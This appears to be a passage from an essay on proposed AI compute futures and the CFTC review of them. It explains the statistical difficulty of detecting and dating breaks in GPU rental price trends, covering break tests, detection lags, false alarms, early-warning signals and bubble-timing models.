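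The contracts missed their launch date. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for public comment in August (Reuters, *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows*, 2026). On 21 September it extended its review by 45 days to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). 龙 reports that on 4 November CME agreed to another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime. The review therefore runs into January 2027, and in early December neither contract was trading. Two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026).

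The regulator's main worry is the index, because companies negotiate most rents in private, a few suppliers dominate the market, and short-term rentals trade in small volumes. A trader holding 10,000 contracts would gain $730,000 if the index rose by 10 cents. Renting 500 processors for a month at a dollar above the market price would cost that trader an extra $365,000, so manipulation would be profitable if those rentals moved the index by 10 cents. Andrawes Bahou, who runs Compute Desk, a start-up developing its own price indexes, warned the regulator that an index built on short-term rentals would very probably attract manipulation. DRW, a trading firm that backs Silicon Data, plans to have three teams trading the new futures.

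CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why its contracts needed a long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

### Hours that nobody can store

Processor time can't be stored, so nobody can buy it cheaply in March and sell it in September. The storage formula therefore does not apply, and the September futures price can be far above or below the March price. It equals the rent that traders expect for September plus a risk premium.

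Computing time is hard to store, which could make the futures curve more useful for dating a break. When oil traders foresee a shortage, they buy and store oil, so the price rises early. A foreseen jump in GPU rents can instead appear on the curve at the date traders expect it. If H100 futures cost $5.00 for every month to June 2027 and $3.50 from September, that would suggest traders expect the shortage to end that summer. Electricity, which is also hard to store, already has forward prices that differ sharply between seasons.

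Computing has some substitutes for storage. A customer who fears a shortage can keep renting processors that it does not need yet, or do a training run early and keep the model. Either would raise today's rent. Processors also last for years, so companies would build more if distant rents were well above the cost of owning a new one. Distant futures prices should therefore stay near that cost, while near-term prices could be far above or below it.

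The risk premium may be large, and even its direction is unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), data centre operators and their lenders lose when rents fall, whereas AI developers lose when the cost of computing rises. Futures will trade below the expected rent, exaggerating any coming fall, if the lenders are more eager to hedge, and above it if the developers are. For electricity, Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon argued in 2002 that the premium of forward prices over expected prices grows when price spikes are likely.

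### Rental contracts as forward prices

Until futures trade, the closest substitute for a forward curve is the difference in rent between short and long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' figures put a six-month contract at about $40 million per megawatt a year and a three-year contract at a little over $20 million. At $20 million a year, three years cost $60 million. The first six months cost $20 million at the short-term price, which leaves $40 million for the other two and a half years. That averages $16 million a year, or about $3.80 per processor-hour instead of $9.50. Read this way, the contracts imply that rents will fall by about 60%, but not when in those two and a half years the fall will happen. The figures also come from different companies that signed at different times.

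The same kind of reading failed in 2025. That October, a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour, 40% less than SemiAnalysis's composite price of $2.84. As a forecast, this gap implied that rents would fall, but they soon rose. Most of the gap was probably a discount for committing to a year, and the gap had been even wider a year earlier.

A more recent pair of prices has yet to be tested. In late November 2026, an H200 rented for $6.88 an hour, while SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5, 27% less. The two prices may also differ in contract length and cluster size. If H200s rent for around $5 on the same index in February, the offer will have been a good forecast, although SpaceX had a reason to price low because it had capacity to fill.

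### Dating a break afterwards

Statistical tests for a break need data from both sides of it. For every possible date, the analyst fits one trend before and another after, adds up the squared errors and keeps the date with the smallest total. With several breaks, the number of possible combinations of dates becomes enormous, but Casini and Perron describe an algorithm that builds the best combination from stretches of consecutive observations. A ten-year monthly record contains only 7,260 such stretches.

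Searching for the date with the strongest evidence of a break makes chance patterns look convincing, so the test has to be stricter. If the analyst names the date in advance and tests one coefficient, the test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst picks the best date from the middle 70% of the record, it must exceed about 8.7, which requires a change about one and a half times as large.

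A longer record hardly helps to date a break, because only the observations near the break matter. In the usual approximation, the 95% range extends about 11*σ*²/*δ*² months on either side of the estimated date, where *σ* is the monthly noise and *δ* is the change in monthly drift. If the drift changes by 0.05, the range extends seven months each way when the noise is 0.04. When the noise is 0.08, it extends 28 months, so the "actual date" in a timing record could be wrong by more than two years.

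Casini and Perron also warn that much of the standard theory excludes errors that accumulate, as they do in a random walk, so analysts of AI costs should usually test monthly changes instead of price levels. One common type of test can become less likely to find a break in the average as the break gets larger, because the unexplained shift inflates the estimate of the noise.

### How soon a new trend shows

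Suppose a rent has been falling with a monthly drift of −0.025, about 26% a year, and the drift changes to +0.025. The change is 0.05 a month. After *n* months the average monthly change has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, so the change reaches two standard errors when

*n* = (2*σ*/0.05)².

Doubling the noise quadruples *n*. With noise of 0.04 a month, *n* is 2.6, so the signal takes about three months. With noise of 0.08, *n* is 10.2, so it takes about eleven months.

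These are typical waits, and detecting the new trend can take longer after an unlucky run of months. The table also shows the time needed for an 80% chance of a signal, and includes a middle row that uses the 7% noise in one-year H100 rents.

| Monthly noise | Typical wait | Wait for an 80% chance | Price above the old trend after the typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3 months | 6 months | 16% |
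| 0.07 | 8 months | 16 months | 49% |
| 0.08 | 11 months | 21 months | 73% |

The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old drift exactly. If the analyst has estimated it from 36 earlier months, the wait rises from eleven months to fifteen.

The H100's turn in late 2025 was quicker to detect because it was so sharp. In a test that starts from the October low, the gap between the rent and its old trend was far below two standard errors in January, almost exactly two in February and well over two in March. By March the rent was already 38% above its low. A buyer who acted then still gained, since rents kept rising until at least October 2026. But the test depends on knowing that October was the low, which nobody could have known at the time.

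B300 rents fell 10% in November 2026. Under the same rule, if their noise is also 7% a month and they had no trend before then, the total fall would have to reach 18% by the end of December, or 22% by the end of January, to count as a signal.

### Updating a forecast after the break

Once a break seems to have begun, the forecaster has to decide how far to abandon the old trend. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, look for a run of forecast errors that have the same sign and keep growing. They first add a correction for each error, which keeps the forecasts from repeating it. They then replace the corrections with a new trend and test which shape fits best. In their simulations the method worked after two or three periods. They illustrate it with quarterly data on British demand for money after the 1984 change in the law on sight deposits, where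 two or three periods would be six to nine months.

If prices scatter around a fixed trend line, forecast errors grow each month. The example above then produces gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in the first three months, and with noise of 0.08 the gap passes two standard deviations in the fourth. If the noise accumulates, as in a random walk, the expected error of each new one-month forecast stays at 0.05 and detection takes eleven months. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk forecast technology costs better than a fixed line, so the eleven-month figure is probably the right one for AI hardware.

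Correcting a forecast too quickly also does harm. The simplest correction adds last month's error to next month's forecast. This removes the bias of 0.05, but last month's noise doubles the variance of the forecast error. With noise of 0.04, the correction improves the forecast because the squared bias (0.0025) is larger than the added variance (0.0016). With noise of 0.08, the added variance is 0.0064, so keeping the old trend for a while is better. At that noise level, averaging the last three errors instead cuts the added variance to 0.0021, which makes the correction barely worth making.

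### The cost of false alarms

A price with an unchanged trend exceeds a two-standard-error threshold by chance in 2.3% of tests. An analyst who tests one series each quarter, using only that quarter's data, would have a false alarm in about 9% of years. With ten unrelated series, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 60%.

How much to trust an alarm also depends on how rare breaks are. Suppose a falling rent turns on average once every ten years, always at the start of a quarter, and the drift changes as above.

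| Monthly noise | Threshold | Chance of catching a turn in its first quarter | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Two standard errors | 57% | 39% |
| 0.04 | Three standard errors | 20% | 79% |
| 0.08 | Two standard errors | 18% | 17% |

Whether a buyer should act on an alarm that is right 39% of the time depends on the cost of each mistake. For example, a developer that rents 1,000 H100s by the month at $2.40 an hour each spends $21 million a year, and could instead fix that price for a year. Fixing it would cost $2.6 million more than renting by the month if the alarm is false and rents keep falling, but would save $3.2 million if the alarm is true. The developer should therefore fix the price only if the chance of a real turn is above 45%. At 39% it should wait, unless it has other evidence, such as sold-out factories, that a turn was already likely. A developer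 that would have to stop work if it lost its processors should act on much weaker signals.

### Signals that claim to come before a break

A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, according to *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009). If a fraction *φ* of each shock remains after one period, the system's variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *φ*²). The variance becomes about four times as large as *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so rising variance may be a sign that the system is about to change.

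The idea has worked in some ecosystems, but it suits prices less well. In a random walk, disturbances never fade, so *φ* is already 1. Even for a price that does recover from shocks, two years of monthly data give an estimate of a *φ* of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.18, so a real rise to 0.7 could easily go unnoticed. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found no slowing in recovery from shocks before stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable. Rising variance doesn't show when a price will break or in which direction. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find apparent warnings by chance.

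Bubble models do give dates. The physicist Didier Sornette's model assumes that buyers copy one another until the price grows faster than exponentially, which cannot continue past a certain time *t*꜀. Without its oscillating terms, the model is

ln *p* = *A* + *B*(*t*꜀ − *t*)^*m*,

with *B* negative and *m* between 0 and 1. Fitting it to past prices gives an estimate of *t*꜀, the most likely date of a crash.

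The table also includes a test by Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011) for whether a price has started to grow explosively. They ran it on past prices of the Nasdaq share index, so its entry is a hindcast. The futures curves are there for comparison.

| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips, Wu and Yu, hindcast | Explosive growth from mid-1995 | Peak in March 2000 | Yes, but nearly five years early |
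| Sornette and Zhou, 2002 | American shares fall from about early 2003 until the first half of 2004 | Rose from March 2003 | No |
| Oil futures, early July 2008 | Price about the same a year later | Fell from mid-July 2008 | No |
| Sornette and colleagues, July 2009 | Chinese shares crash on 17–27 July 2009 | Peak on 4 August 2009 | Yes, eight days early |
| Oil futures, June 2014 | Gentle fall | Steep fall from that summer | Yes, but far too small |

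The Chinese forecast was very close, as shares in Shanghai fell by more than a fifth in the rest of August. But the same research programme's forecast for American shares seven years earlier was wrong, and there are too few published cases to tell how often the model is right.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, used a fairer sample that included every American industry whose share prices had at least doubled in two years, whether or not they later crashed. Of 40 such booms, 21 ended in a crash within the next two years. Even in those, prices typically kept rising for months after reaching that threshold. A rapid rise is therefore a real warning, but the chance of a crash within two years is only about even, and its timing is uncertain.

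These models also probably do not apply to processor rents, because a speculative bubble needs something that people can buy and hold in the hope of selling it for more, and nobody can hold an hour of computing. Memory chips fit the description better, since buyers can stockpile them. A test for explosive growth would probably have given a signal early in 2026, when contract prices of ordinary memory nearly doubled in a quarter. But buyers already knew by then that prices were soaring, and they wanted to know when the rise would end.
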